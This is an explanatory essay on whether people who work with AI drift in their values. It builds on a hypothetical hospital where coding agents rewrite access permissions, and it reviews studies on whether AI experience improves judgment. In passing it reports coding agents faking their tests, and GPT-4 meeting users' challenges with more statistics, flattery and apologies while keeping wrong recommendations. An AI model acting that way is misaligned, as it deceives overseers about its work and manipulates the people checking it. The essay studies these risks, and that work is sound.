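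The exception is less useful when the statement is hard to read. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Any mathematician who knows Lean would notice. But the company Axiom has published a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and the relevant definitions run to about 5,600 lines. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

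Some familiarity with AI is useful even here. When Anthropic asked the same author to look at its 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, he first put them in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. He then refused to vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, which took a machine with 96 processor cores. A reviewer used to colleagues' code might have skipped the sandbox.

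Judging importance is harder to hand over to a program. Chandra and colleagues report that agents asked to suggest new physics problems dwell on details that people would probably find uninteresting, though they present this as an impression, not a measurement. Credit is also getting harder to judge. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI is named as the author of the Navier–Stokes paper, while the paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced the result together. To divide the credit fairly, a judge would need some idea of what the models can do on their own.

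A hospital could use the same approach in a limited way. If the coding agent supplied a machine-checked proof that no ward clerk can open another ward's records, the panel could judge that point without knowing how agents fake their tests. It would still have to decide whether clerks should be barred from other wards' records, and what should happen when one clerk covers two wards at night.

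## Dividing the work: values from one panel, facts from another

If a proof checker can establish what the new permissions do while the panel decides what they should do, perhaps people can divide the rest of the work the same way. The unexposed panel would say which consequences matter and how much. Engineers who use coding agents would say what the rewrite does, how much time it saves doctors and how likely it is to leak records. The hospital would multiply the panel's weights by the engineers' estimates and add up the results. The panel wouldn't need to be familiar with AI, and it would matter less if the engineers' values had drifted, as long as their estimates were still good.

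### A precedent in Denver

In 1974 the Denver police department wanted new handgun ammunition because its round-nosed bullets did not reliably stop a person from firing back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, called it an outlawed dum-dum bullet that caused worse injuries, and both sides appealed to ballistics experts. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe how Hammond, a psychologist, and his colleague Adelman intervened. Hammond and Adelman thought that policy makers were acting as unqualified ballistics experts and ballistics experts as poor policy makers.

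Hammond and Adelman therefore asked the policy makers only what a bullet should accomplish. The policy makers wanted it to stop the person shot, avoid serious injury and spare bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each aim. With the aims weighted equally, the ratings favored a bullet that did better than the old one on all three, and both the police and the city council accepted it. Adelman later concluded more generally that policy makers should make the value judgments and technical experts the factual ones, with an explicit method for combining them.

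Denver was an easy case, though. The new bullet beat the old one on every count, so the city did not have to decide how much extra injury it would accept for more stopping power. The hospital's rewrite makes access faster but leaks more likely, so the verdict depends on how much weight each gets. Denver's policy makers also knew what it means for a bystander to be shot, while the hospital's panel may have a much vaguer idea of what it is weighing.

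### Two approvals that should have been a rejection

A small example with invented numbers shows what the hospital could gain by dividing the work. Each group uses the earlier weighted sum, with the minus sign for harm written out:

Score = benefit weight × perceived benefit − harm weight × perceived harm

The true benefit is 5 and the true harm is 6. Both panels estimate the benefit correctly and give it a weight of 1. The unexposed panel also gives harm a weight of 1, but it takes the passed tests at face value and estimates the harm at only 2. The exposed panel, made up of the engineers, correctly estimates the harm at 6 but has come to give it a weight of only 0.5.

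| Who is judging | Harm weight | Perceived harm | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed panel | 1 | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 | Approve |
| Exposed panel | 0.5 | 6 | 5 − 3 = 2 | Approve |
| Unexposed panel's weights with the true facts | 1 | 6 | 5 − 6 = −1 | Reject |

Both groups the hospital asked said yes, so it sees no reason to look further, even though the answer should be no according to the values the panel is meant to preserve.

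Comparing the scores as well as the verdicts would not help much. The engineers' score is one point lower than the panel's. Like the experienced engineer's change of mind, this gap has two parts, but here they nearly cancel out. Correcting the facts while keeping the panel's weights lowers the score from 3 to −1, a knowledge effect of −4. Lowering the harm weight while keeping the correct facts then raises it from −1 to 2, a drift effect of +3. Anyone who read the total gap of −1 as a measure of drift would wrongly conclude that the engineers had become slightly more cautious.

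The hospital can separate the two effects by briefing the unexposed panel on the facts and asking it to score again. If the members accept that the harm is 6 and keep their weights, their score falls to −1. The change in their score is the knowledge effect, and the remaining difference between them and the engineers is the drift effect. Briefing the panel before measuring drift helps because drift is hard to detect when the perceived harm is low. At a perceived harm of 2, halving the harm weight would raise the score by only one point, from 3 to 4.

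This works only if the engineers have the facts right. If they had missed part of the problem and put the harm at 3, the briefed panel would score the rewrite at 2 and approve it. The engineers' values can also affect which facts they find. The philosopher Douglas notes wide agreement that scientists need more than purely scientific values to choose projects and set limits on their methods. An engineer who no longer minds leaks may not think to test for one, and the briefing would then omit the harm.

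The briefing also must not change the panel's weights, and even a true statement may change them. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) told people how common various behaviours were. People judged a behaviour more moral when they learned it was common and less moral when they learned it was uncommon, and the effect was larger for common behaviours. Their views shifted less on harm than on fairness and convention, but a shift on harm could still change the panel's decision. Suppose the briefing mentions that most hospitals already let agents rewrite their permissions. If that lowers the panel's harm weight from 1 to 0.8, the briefed score becomes 5 − 4.8 = 0.2, and the panel approves a rewrite it would otherwise have rejected.

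### Words that describe and judge at once

In the example, the harm is a number that one group can estimate and another can weigh. People rarely talk about right and wrong like that. They call a nurse cruel or a software change reckless, which both describes what happened and condemns it. Philosophers call such concepts thick, in contrast to thin ones like "bad" and "wrong", which evaluate something but describe little of it. The term comes from Bernard Williams, who held that thick concepts are both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains. Whether a change is reckless depends on what the engineers did, and if it is reckless, that is a reason to stop it. Hilary Putnam was among the philosophers who saw thick concepts as a challenge to any sharp division between facts and values.

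Dividing the work between two panels is also vulnerable to a shift in what people count as reckless. Suppose the unexposed panel says that avoiding reckless changes is very important, and the engineers report which changes are reckless. After years of working with agents, the engineers may no longer apply the word to a change of several hundred files that nobody has read. They might then give recklessness exactly the weight the panel gives it and still approve nearly everything. Comparing the two groups' weights would not reveal the shift.

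One solution would be a checklist that lets engineers apply the panel's words mechanically. Philippa Foot argued that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. If "reckless" follows from a plain description in the same way, engineers could apply it whatever their own values. Critics reply that the same reasoning leads from "this is an overt sexual display" to "this is lewd", and from there to "this is bad in a way". But many people accept the description and see nothing bad about the display.

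John McDowell had a deeper doubt about checklists. He imagined an outsider trying to learn a moral word from a close-knit community without understanding what its members care about. McDowell argued that the outsider could not work out which new cases the members would apply the word to. For instance, someone who cannot even imagine sharing a certain kind of sexual morality would struggle to predict what its followers will call lewd.

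R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn, however, thought that thick concepts can be split into a description and an evaluation. According to Stephan Burton, "selfish" means roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". The details of the instance matter, so taking a benefit for yourself may not be selfish if two other people could have had it, but may be if seven could. If "reckless" has the same structure, engineers can report that a change takes risks, but to call it reckless they must also judge whether this is one of the bad instances. So even if Burton is right about what such words mean, it is no safer for the panel to let the engineers decide whether the word applies.

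The hospital could avoid much of the difficulty by asking the engineers plainer questions, such as whether anyone has read the new code and whether the hospital could reverse the change within an hour. The panel would then use the answers to decide whether to call the change reckless. The people whose values are supposed to count would apply the word themselves, but they would have to look at individual cases and not just supply a list of weights in advance.

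### Judging the features and judging the rule

There is experimental evidence that it matters who applies the rule and what they think they are doing. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) made up four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rules about dogs, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content for meals. For each code, they collected 2,000 pictures or snippets of text.

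Twenty people looked at each item without seeing the code and ticked which of the three features were present. If a person ticked any of them, the researchers counted that as a judgment that the item broke the code. Another twenty read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Since the code depended only on the three features, the two methods should have given the same results.

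People who judged the rule directly found fewer violations. On average, the share of people whose answers amounted to "violation" was less than 8 percentage points lower for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points lower for meals and dogs. When meals were tested individually, the difference was statistically significant for 37.8% of them, and for 63.3% of those whose features people disagreed about.

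The people judging the rule might have answered differently because they knew more about the setting, since a skirt can be short for an office and unremarkable at a party. To test this, the researchers told another group what the features were for, such as checking that clothes were suitable for an office or school. This group's answers still differed from those of the people judging the rule. It also made little difference whether people gave their verdict before or after ticking the features.

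Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging someone because a wrong verdict may hurt a person, whereas a wrong description is only a factual mistake. They offer this as one interpretation and did not test it directly.

If they are right, dividing the work would leave some questions of value to the engineers. How much benefit of the doubt to give is one such question, so the unexposed panel should answer it. But people seem to answer it while deciding whether a borderline feature is present, which in the hospital would be the engineers' job. Suppose the panel's rule is to reject any change that gives staff excessive access to records. Engineers filling in a form might tick "excessive" for a change that the panel would have let pass. An AI system trained on the combined verdicts could then learn the same mistake. Models that Balagopalan and colleagues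 trained on the feature labels found violations too readily, and the loss of accuracy was comparable to that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels.

Those figures are not a forecast for hospitals. The labellers were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and the rules were fictional. The same kind of people answered both questions, so the study does not show what would happen if the fact-finders were experts whose own values had shifted. The researchers also combined the features with a strict if-then rule, which turns a single doubtful tick into a violation. A weighted sum would be less strict. The hospital could soften the effect further by asking engineers how likely a leak is and letting the panel decide how much risk is too much. This would not help with words like "excessive", where the doubt is about how to describe the access rather than what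 will happen.

Other research they discuss gives a reason to keep fact-finders away from verdicts. Holyoak and colleagues found that as people move towards a verdict, their reading of ambiguous evidence shifts to support it. Engineers who want the rewrite approved may therefore come to see the risk of leaks as smaller. If they only reported facts and someone else decided what to do, they would have less of a verdict to defend. But they would still know what the panel was deciding, and many would have a view on it.

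### What the panel would want if it knew more

When the hospital combines the panel's weights with the engineers' facts and gets −1, it is in effect claiming to know what the panel would have decided with better information. Philosophers have long argued about similar claims, mostly in trying to say what is good for a person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives a counterexample to the simplest view, that something is good for you if you want it. You might want a powerful drug because you don't know what it will do to you in the long run.

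So defenders of this approach looked to what people would want if they knew the facts. They added that people must also be able to understand the facts, reason well, and have experienced the alternatives. Someone who meets all these conditions may be very different from the actual person. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has studied mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. The informed self wants to spend the day on a hard problem, but that is little evidence of what would be good for the labourer.

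Peter Railton answered by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his view, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. The theorem-loving self can then recommend something other than theorems. Philosophers call such theories full-information accounts of value.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, argues that informed wishes have more authority than actual ones because they rest on an accurate understanding of what each option would be like, an idea he traces in part to Mill's competent judges. He compares this to finding out someone's favourite ice cream. A careful tester clears the person's palate between flavours and varies the order so that they taste each one properly. The tester can do this without having a winner in mind. Railton and Sobel were writing about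 a person's own good, so their arguments apply only loosely to a panel that decides for patients. But the reasoning favours the briefed panel's −1 over the 3 it gave when it had misunderstood the harm.

Sobel had also published some of the best-known objections to full-information accounts in 1994, and Connie Rosati raised related ones a year later. Both doubted that anyone could be fully informed. An adviser would need to know what it is like to live very different lives, but living one life can make a person unable to appreciate another. Reviewing Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of "resolute obtuseness". Anyone who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they would have no character of their own on which to base a preference.

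Sobel considered an adviser who lives through each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. A LessWrong post co-written by the user crazy88 summarises Sobel's objections to this idea. Remembering a life from an entirely different point of view may be nothing like living it, so the adviser might still misjudge it. The process might also drive the adviser insane.

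Norlin points out that these arguments are aimed at full information, and that a more modest account could rely only on what people would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing. The hospital's panel needs even less knowledge, because it only has to know how the rewrite would affect patients and staff, and its members can learn that without living several lives.

Rosati's other objection is harder for the hospital to avoid. She argued that a person may not care about what her informed self cares about, and may feel that this self is "not really her". Norlin compares this to telling someone who hates chocolate to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would want it. A panel member might halve the weight she gives to leaks if she spent five years working with coding agents. The hospital could treat that later self as a wiser adviser,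 or as effectively a different person with different concerns.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, would be wary of the later self. In the discussion under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post crazy88 co-wrote, he argued that living a certain life does not automatically make a person its best judge. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he did not want that prediction to count as a reason to give him any. He preferred to separate people's basic values from their factual beliefs and replace the beliefs with more accurate ones. The hospital does much the same when it combines the true harm of 6 with the panel's original weight of 1.

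But most changes of mind are not much like addiction, and the hospital needs a way to tell which ones to respect. Shemmer discusses an informed self who has a religious conversion that the facts allow but do not require. It would be unreasonable for the actual person to convert just because this self recommends it. Shemmer suggests that an informed self should give only advice that the actual person could reasonably accept in principle. The person could accept advice without seeing the justification themselves, if someone they have good reason to trust can see it.

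A hospital could use this as a test for drift by asking the engineers to explain to the unexposed panel why they now mind leaks half as much. They might say that the hospital can now detect and stop a leak within minutes. That is a fact about the size of the harm, so it belongs in the estimates and the weight can stay where it was. Or they might point to a consideration that the panel had overlooked and now finds convincing, which gives the panel a good reason to change its own weight. If the engineers can say only that people get used to leaks, the panel would be justified in calling the change drift.

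The LessWrong post discusses a "parliament" in which different versions of one person vote and bargain. Splitting the difference between the panel and the engineers is less neutral than it sounds. If the panel's harm weight of 1 and the engineers' 0.5 counted equally, the average would be 0.75 and the score 5 − 4.5 = 0.5, so the hospital would approve the rewrite. Any harm weight below about 0.83 leads to approval, so a fairly small concession to the engineers is enough to reverse the panel's answer.

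### Preferences that come only with experience

So far the panel has had its own weights, and the only question has been which facts to combine them with. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, L. A. Paul (2015) argues that for some choices people don't have such weights yet. Paul borrows a thought experiment about Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary has learned all the science of colour, but she doesn't know what it is like to see red. Paul adds that Mary also can't know whether red will delight or frighten her, so she can't say in advance how much seeing it would be worth to her.

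Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not learn any other way, and personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be them, for example by replacing their core preferences. Having a first child is usually both. Paul concludes that people who decide whether to have a child based on what they think it would be like for them are not choosing rationally. Testimony does not solve the problem. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone who has never eaten durian may hear that it smells like dead rats and still not know how they will value the taste.

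If anything about living or working with AI is like this, a briefing cannot do what it did in the worked example, because there would be only a guess to combine with the right facts, instead of the original harm weight of 1. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, also point out that when people can foresee that a choice will change their preferences, it is unclear whether they should go only by their current preferences or also consider their future ones.

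The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects replies from several philosophers who think Paul overstates how little people can know beforehand. Elizabeth Harman argues that caring for a much younger sibling gives people some evidence of what parenthood is like, and Meena Krishnamurthy makes a similar point about babysitting or raising a cat. Nathaniel Sharadin notes that parenthood predictably brings a lack of money and sleep, which many graduate students have already experienced. Amy Kind thinks that a person with a good enough imagination could work up from babysitting to imagining being a parent. Paul replies to Harman that anyone whose earlier experience was similar enough has already been through the transformation.

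These replies are fairly encouraging for an unexposed panel. Its members have probably relied on a contractor whose work they could not check, or signed a form they had not read properly. They can draw on such experiences when they imagine depending on an agent. But Nomy Arpaly warns that people are often overconfident about what they can imagine, and so dismiss testimony that would have corrected them, as when relatives do not believe a depressed person's account of depression. Panel members might dismiss what the engineers tell them just as quickly.

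Sarah Moss points out that a survey of people who have had an experience may not predict how a particular person would find it. Suppose half of all women who have given birth describe it as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who declined an epidural do. A woman who might decline one cannot conclude that she has a 50% chance of finding birth miraculous. Likewise, if 70% of engineers said they did not miss reading code, a panel member could not assume a 70% chance that she would feel the same, because people who stayed away from AI while their colleagues took it up may well differ from those colleagues in ways that affect whether they would miss it.

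Paul is concerned with choices that depend on what the outcome will be like for the person choosing, but the hospital's decision about permissions depends mostly on what happens to other people. Panel members do not need to have used a coding agent to understand what it means for a patient when her employer learns her HIV status. The problem would be more serious if the hospital asked whether lonely patients should have an AI companion to talk to at night, because much of the value would depend on what it is like to confide in one. Panel members who had never done so could judge the privacy risks but would have to guess how comforting it is.

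### What an uninformed panel can still answer

An unexposed panel is most reliable when judging general priorities and familiar wrongs. It can say that patients' safety matters more than administrative convenience, or that a clerk should not read a neighbour's psychiatric notes out of curiosity. It can also condemn a hospital for telling patients its software passed safety tests that nobody ran. The deception is the same whether a contractor or an AI agent wrote the false report, so the panel loses little by not knowing how agents work.

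Trade-offs are different because people cannot weigh amounts they do not understand. A harm weight of 1 means that one unit of harm cancels out one unit of benefit, which is meaningless until someone explains what the units are. Most of the panel might say that privacy matters more than speed. But the same people, with the same values, might choose speed if asked whether to accept a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of exposing 200 records to treat every emergency patient four minutes sooner.

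The panel could answer even this question after a short explanation, because its members know what four minutes can mean in an emergency. They would find it much harder to say how much line-by-line review the hospital should give up to fix security holes a month earlier. Someone who doesn't know what such review catches or misses in agent-written code cannot say what the hospital would be giving up. The engineers could translate the question into expected leaks and delays, but they would be choosing which consequences to include, and might leave out the ones they had stopped minding.

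The panel must therefore be able to ask about consequences nobody has mentioned, and to decline to answer when it does not understand a trade-off. If members feel they have to give a number anyway, the hospital will record a guess as one of their values, and may later mistake an engineer's disagreement with that guess for drift.

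## Does experience with AI make people better judges of it?

Splitting the work between two groups makes sense only if using coding agents has taught the engineers something the panel doesn't know. This is a reasonable assumption, since people often get better at judging what they handle every day. But researchers have studied it most closely in one fairly narrow task, telling AI-written text from human writing, and the most detailed study of that task had nine participants.

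### Recognising AI-written text

For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) took 150 articles from eight American publications and had language models write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. They divided the 300 articles into five batches of 60, half human and half AI, and changed the model or disguised its text from one batch to the next. Freelancers labelled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a paragraph explaining their choice. Nobody trained them or told them which answers were wrong.

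Nine people read the first batch, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the AI articles. The four who rarely or never used chatbots for writing did close to chance, catching 56.7% of the AI articles but also flagging about 52% of the human ones. The five who often used chatbots to write or edit caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged about 4%.

False alarms matter more where AI text is rarer than it was in this test. If 100 of every 1,000 documents came from AI, the inexperienced readers would flag about 57 of those and 468 of the others, so about one flag in nine would be right. The frequent users would flag about 93 of the AI documents and 36 of the others, so nearly three in four of their flags would be right. An unexposed panel is supposed to work without AI advice, but if its members are like the inexperienced readers, they are unlikely to be able to tell whether a chatbot wrote their briefing.

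Many of the inexperienced readers' ideas about AI writing were wrong. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the frequent users knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". They expected people to write more grammatically than AI, but people make more mistakes. They also treated a neutral tone as a sign of AI, so they mistook many journalists' writing for AI output.

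The frequent users noticed larger patterns too, such as optimistic but vague endings and quoted experts who all sounded alike. One noticed that the models kept reusing names. About two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude mentioned an Emily or a Sarah.

The inexperienced readers were also overconfident. Their answers were nearly random, but their confidence averaged 4.03 out of 5, not far below the frequent users' 4.39. Letting a panel decline questions it doesn't understand helps only if its members can tell when they don't understand, and these four readers apparently could not. The frequent users' confidence fell when the articles got harder, so it gave at least some indication of how reliable their answers were.

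It is less clear that using chatbots gave the five their skill. Russell and colleagues started with five readers, and only one, who edited AI text every day, did well. They then recruited ten more people who used chatbots often and had edited AI text. To qualify, each recruit had to get at least four right out of five articles that had fooled most of the original readers, and then at least 54 of the 60 in the first batch. Only four passed both tests, although the other six had similar experience. Picking the best readers was sensible because the study aimed to find the upper limit of human ability, but it means the 92.7% describes people chosen for their accuracy.

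The kind of experience also seems to matter. One of the four readers who did badly used chatbots daily but worked in finance and operations. The other three wrote, edited or taught English, so working with words was not enough either. People may learn to recognise AI text by editing a lot of it, but nine readers are too few to be sure.

### Familiarity that goes out of date

While the study was under way, OpenAI released o1-Pro, a new kind of model that none of the readers had seen. Four of the five frequent users still caught at least 90% of its articles. The fifth, a copyeditor who used ChatGPT every day, caught 16.7%, down from between 86.7% and 100% in the first three batches.

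The copyeditor had started to take contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer. The copyeditor mentioned formality in two thirds of the explanations for this batch and in none for the previous two batches. Earlier models had usually written formally unless told otherwise, but o1-Pro often did not.

For the last batch, Russell and colleagues paid the five readers to write down the clues they used, combined these into a guide, and told o1-Pro to write articles that would get past anyone following it. Despite using ChatGPT every day, the copyeditor caught none of the 30. A hospital that checked the copyeditor's record after the third batch would have had no reason to worry.

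Another reader caught only 80% of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones. This reader relied heavily on vocabulary and knew the words typical of ChatGPT, but not those typical of Claude. Three other readers who had never used Claude caught nearly all of its articles, so some clues carry over between models better than others.

The five did much better as a group. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, an o1-Pro piece that three of them thought a human had written. If five people are each right 94% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority will be wrong only about 0.2% of the time. Readers' mistakes are never entirely unrelated, but these five looked for different things, so four of them could outvote the copyeditor. Five people who all learned from the same list of clues would be more likely to make the same mistakes.

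The hospital's engineers may face the same problem as the copyeditor. They know how coding agents fake tests because they have caught particular agents doing it. If the supplier replaces the model, the new one may fake tests differently, or fail in a way the engineers have learned to take as a sign of good work. Experience is therefore more useful if someone keeps testing it on work from the latest model that contains known faults.

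### A larger study with a gloomier answer

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) concluded in *Can Humans Tell?* that people cannot reliably recognise AI text. On their website, JudgeGPT, 1,054 participants read fragments of news and used one slider to rate whether a person or a machine had written each, and another to rate whether it was legitimate or fake. On average, they rated human and AI text almost identically, and this held for all six models, including small ones that anyone can download.

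This is compatible with the earlier result, because a few people who are very good would barely change an average over a thousand. Loth and colleagues found that people who said they knew more about fake news were better at identifying who wrote a piece, with a correlation of 0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation. But that is familiarity with misinformation rather than with AI. Loth and colleagues also asked participants how familiar they were with AI, but give no result for that question.

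The study has other weaknesses. About 98% of the fragments came from AI, which left very little human writing for comparison. Loth and colleagues also say that each participant judged at least five fragments, which would make at least 5,270 judgments, but they report only 2,318.

Participants reportedly improved over the first 15 to 20 fragments of a session, then got worse after about 30 and called more of them fake. If this is right, a tired panel might also start rejecting more changes, and the hospital could mistake the panel's fatigue for stricter values. Short sessions would help, as would repeating a few early cases at the end.

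### Judging whether the work is any good

Recognising machine writing is a different skill from judging its quality. Russell and colleagues did not examine whether the articles were accurate, and a reader who spots an invented person named Emily still has to find out whether the rest is true. Studies of how people judge quality have mostly compared them by their knowledge of the subject, not their experience with AI.

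For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 trained writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programmes, to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. Three language models wrote imitations from the same instructions. The writers and 131 members of the public then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers did not see their own work.

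The writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs, while the public did in 44.0%. The writers also agreed with each other far more than the public did. Members of the public often praised a passage for being easy to follow. One complained about the very long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, although they were characteristic of his style.

The writers' advantage over the public disappeared when the AI improved. Chakrabarty and Dhillon trained GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. This time the writers preferred the AI passage in 62.2% of pairs, and the public preferred it in 68.9%. The researchers suggest that the training removed the clichés and overwrought phrasing that the writers had been noticing. When the writers learned that they had chosen AI passages, several lost faith in their taste, and one worried about having chosen "the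 easier as opposed to the more unique".

Someone who prefers an AI passage may have picked the better one, so this may not be a mistake like the copyeditor's labelling of a human article as AI. The first result does show that subject knowledge can reveal flaws other people miss, and a panel of people kept away from AI could have that knowledge.

People who know a subject well can still disagree about an AI's answers. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the last message in conversations between patients or doctors and an AI system. A safe answer would admit that something was missing or ask about it. Two independent clinicians each judged the same 50 answers without knowing which model had written them. One passed 52% of them as safe and the other 70%, and they disagreed on 13 of the 50. Four AI judges were mostly more lenient, passing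 between 66% and 84%.

As in the hospital example, the verdicts alone don't show whether the clinicians noticed different things or wanted different amounts of caution. Poorly made test cases also account for much of the gap. Many of the messages broke off mid-word, and the clinician who was stricter overall passed 42% of those, while the other passed 68%. On the 12 cases where the message ended cleanly, the clinician who was stricter overall was slightly more lenient, passing 83% against 75%.

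Afrasyab did not include lay judges or compare clinicians by their use of AI, so the study cannot show whether experience helps. It does suggest that a gap of 18 percentage points between the panel and the engineers would not be good evidence of value drift, because two clinicians can differ by that much on the same answers. The hospital needs to know how much the engineers disagree among themselves before it interprets their disagreement with the panel.

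### Checking an AI that is usually right

Knowing that an AI is usually right helps a judge avoid rejecting good work, but it can also make the exceptions harder to find.

In the main experiment of *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers each answered 48 difficult questions about surgery, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first estimated how likely each of two answers was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. A randomly chosen half also got GPT-4's suggestions for checking its answer.

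GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants who received suggestions were right on 73%, and those who didn't were right on 74%. Both groups would have done at least as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer and skipping the research, which took about 16 hours per person. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, though their confidence rose more when the answers were right. Many took finding no evidence against an answer as a sign that it was correct. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% of those suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

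These participants lacked subject knowledge, so the engineers might do better on code. But the result suggests that telling a panel only an agent's success rate is risky. Someone who has heard that an agent is right 98% of the time, and who can't find a fault after an hour of looking, will naturally conclude that there isn't one. To find the remaining errors, the panel also needs to know where the agent is likely to make them.

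Asking the AI to defend its answer may not help either. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Researchers logged 4,339 prompts, many of them attempts to check what GPT-4 had said. When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 supplied more statistics in its favour. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to try harder, but kept the recommendation. It argued more forcefully as consultants kept pushing, even when it was wrong. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, which may include people who never challenged GPT-4.

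Questioning a colleague is a good way to check their report, because someone who hasn't done the work tends to run out of answers, but a language model can always produce more. A judge might learn this from experience, but the study, as Walsh describes it, did not compare consultants used to AI with those new to it. The resulting advice, to check facts outside the chat, is also easy to pass on to people who have never used a chatbot.

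People who know that AI can be wrong may still not challenge its answers. BCG Henderson Institute's *How people create and destroy value with gen AI* (2023) reports an experiment with more than 750 of the firm's consultants. On a business problem beyond GPT-4's abilities, those who used it did 23% worse than those who worked without it. According to BCG Henderson Institute, even participants warned that the tool could give wrong answers did not challenge its output.

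There is slight evidence that repeated contact with AI can make people harder for it to persuade, which a warning did not do. In *Large language models are more persuasive than incentivized human persuaders*, people paired with an AI persuader were persuaded less as the experiment went on. They may have begun to recognise its style, perhaps without realising that it was a machine, or the novelty of such a fluent partner may have worn off. But becoming harder to persuade improves a person's judgment only if they resist bad arguments more than good ones. Someone who becomes equally resistant to both will be misled less often but will also reject more good arguments.

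### What AI can do now and what it will do later

A panel may also have to judge AI in general, for example when the hospital asks whether to sign a five-year contract for coding agents. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked much the same questions of US adults and of staff at Anthropic, who work with AI far more than most people. A Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff had similar views of what AI could already do.

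Sacher and colleagues report that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff thought AI would by then be able to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers. Staff's own use of AI may be part of the reason. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of the public said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less.

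The agreement about the present is mildly reassuring for a panel, but many of the adults surveyed use AI themselves, so they cannot stand in for people who don't. Nobody can yet say which group is the better judge of the future. The staff may know more about how fast AI is improving, but they also chose to work for an AI company, which people who expect little of AI are less likely to do.

### An experiment nobody has run

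None of these studies gave AI experience to a random half of a group of non-users and then compared the two halves. *Confirmation bias* randomly assigned GPT-4's research suggestions, but not previous experience of AI. The frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study had chosen to use chatbots or had jobs that required it. People who already judge prose well may be more likely to get work editing AI text, in which case their skill came before their experience.

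The strongest evidence that experience helps is therefore for recognising AI text, and that evidence is a correlation in a very small group. The raters who got better at checking Gemini's sentences between rounds had practised that particular task, and there was no comparison group without practice. None of these studies tested whether using AI helps people find a hole in a hospital's permissions or notice that an agent has faked a test. It may well help, since it is hard to look for a kind of fault one has never heard of. But people can learn about a fault without using the tool that produces it, and these studies do not separate the effect of using AI from the effect of knowing about its faults.

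If the hospital gave coding agents to half of its thirty panel members, it could also run a small version of the missing experiment. It would choose the fifteen by lot and have them work with the agents for three months. Then all thirty would review the same set of changes, some of them with planted faults. The set would also need changes without faults, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted fault. Some of the changes should come from a model that nobody on the panel has used, to show whether what the fifteen learned applies to other models.

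With thirty people, the hospital could detect only a large effect. If their scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a difference of less than about 11 points between the two halves could easily be due to chance. The test would also use up half of the hospital's unexposed panel.

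## Does using AI erode skill, and who will work without it?

The fifteen panel members who worked with coding agents would learn how agents go wrong, but they might also get worse at finding faults by themselves, so they might not become better reviewers. The engineers may already be losing this skill. Research on this kind of deskilling is recent, and its best-known result comes from medicine.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

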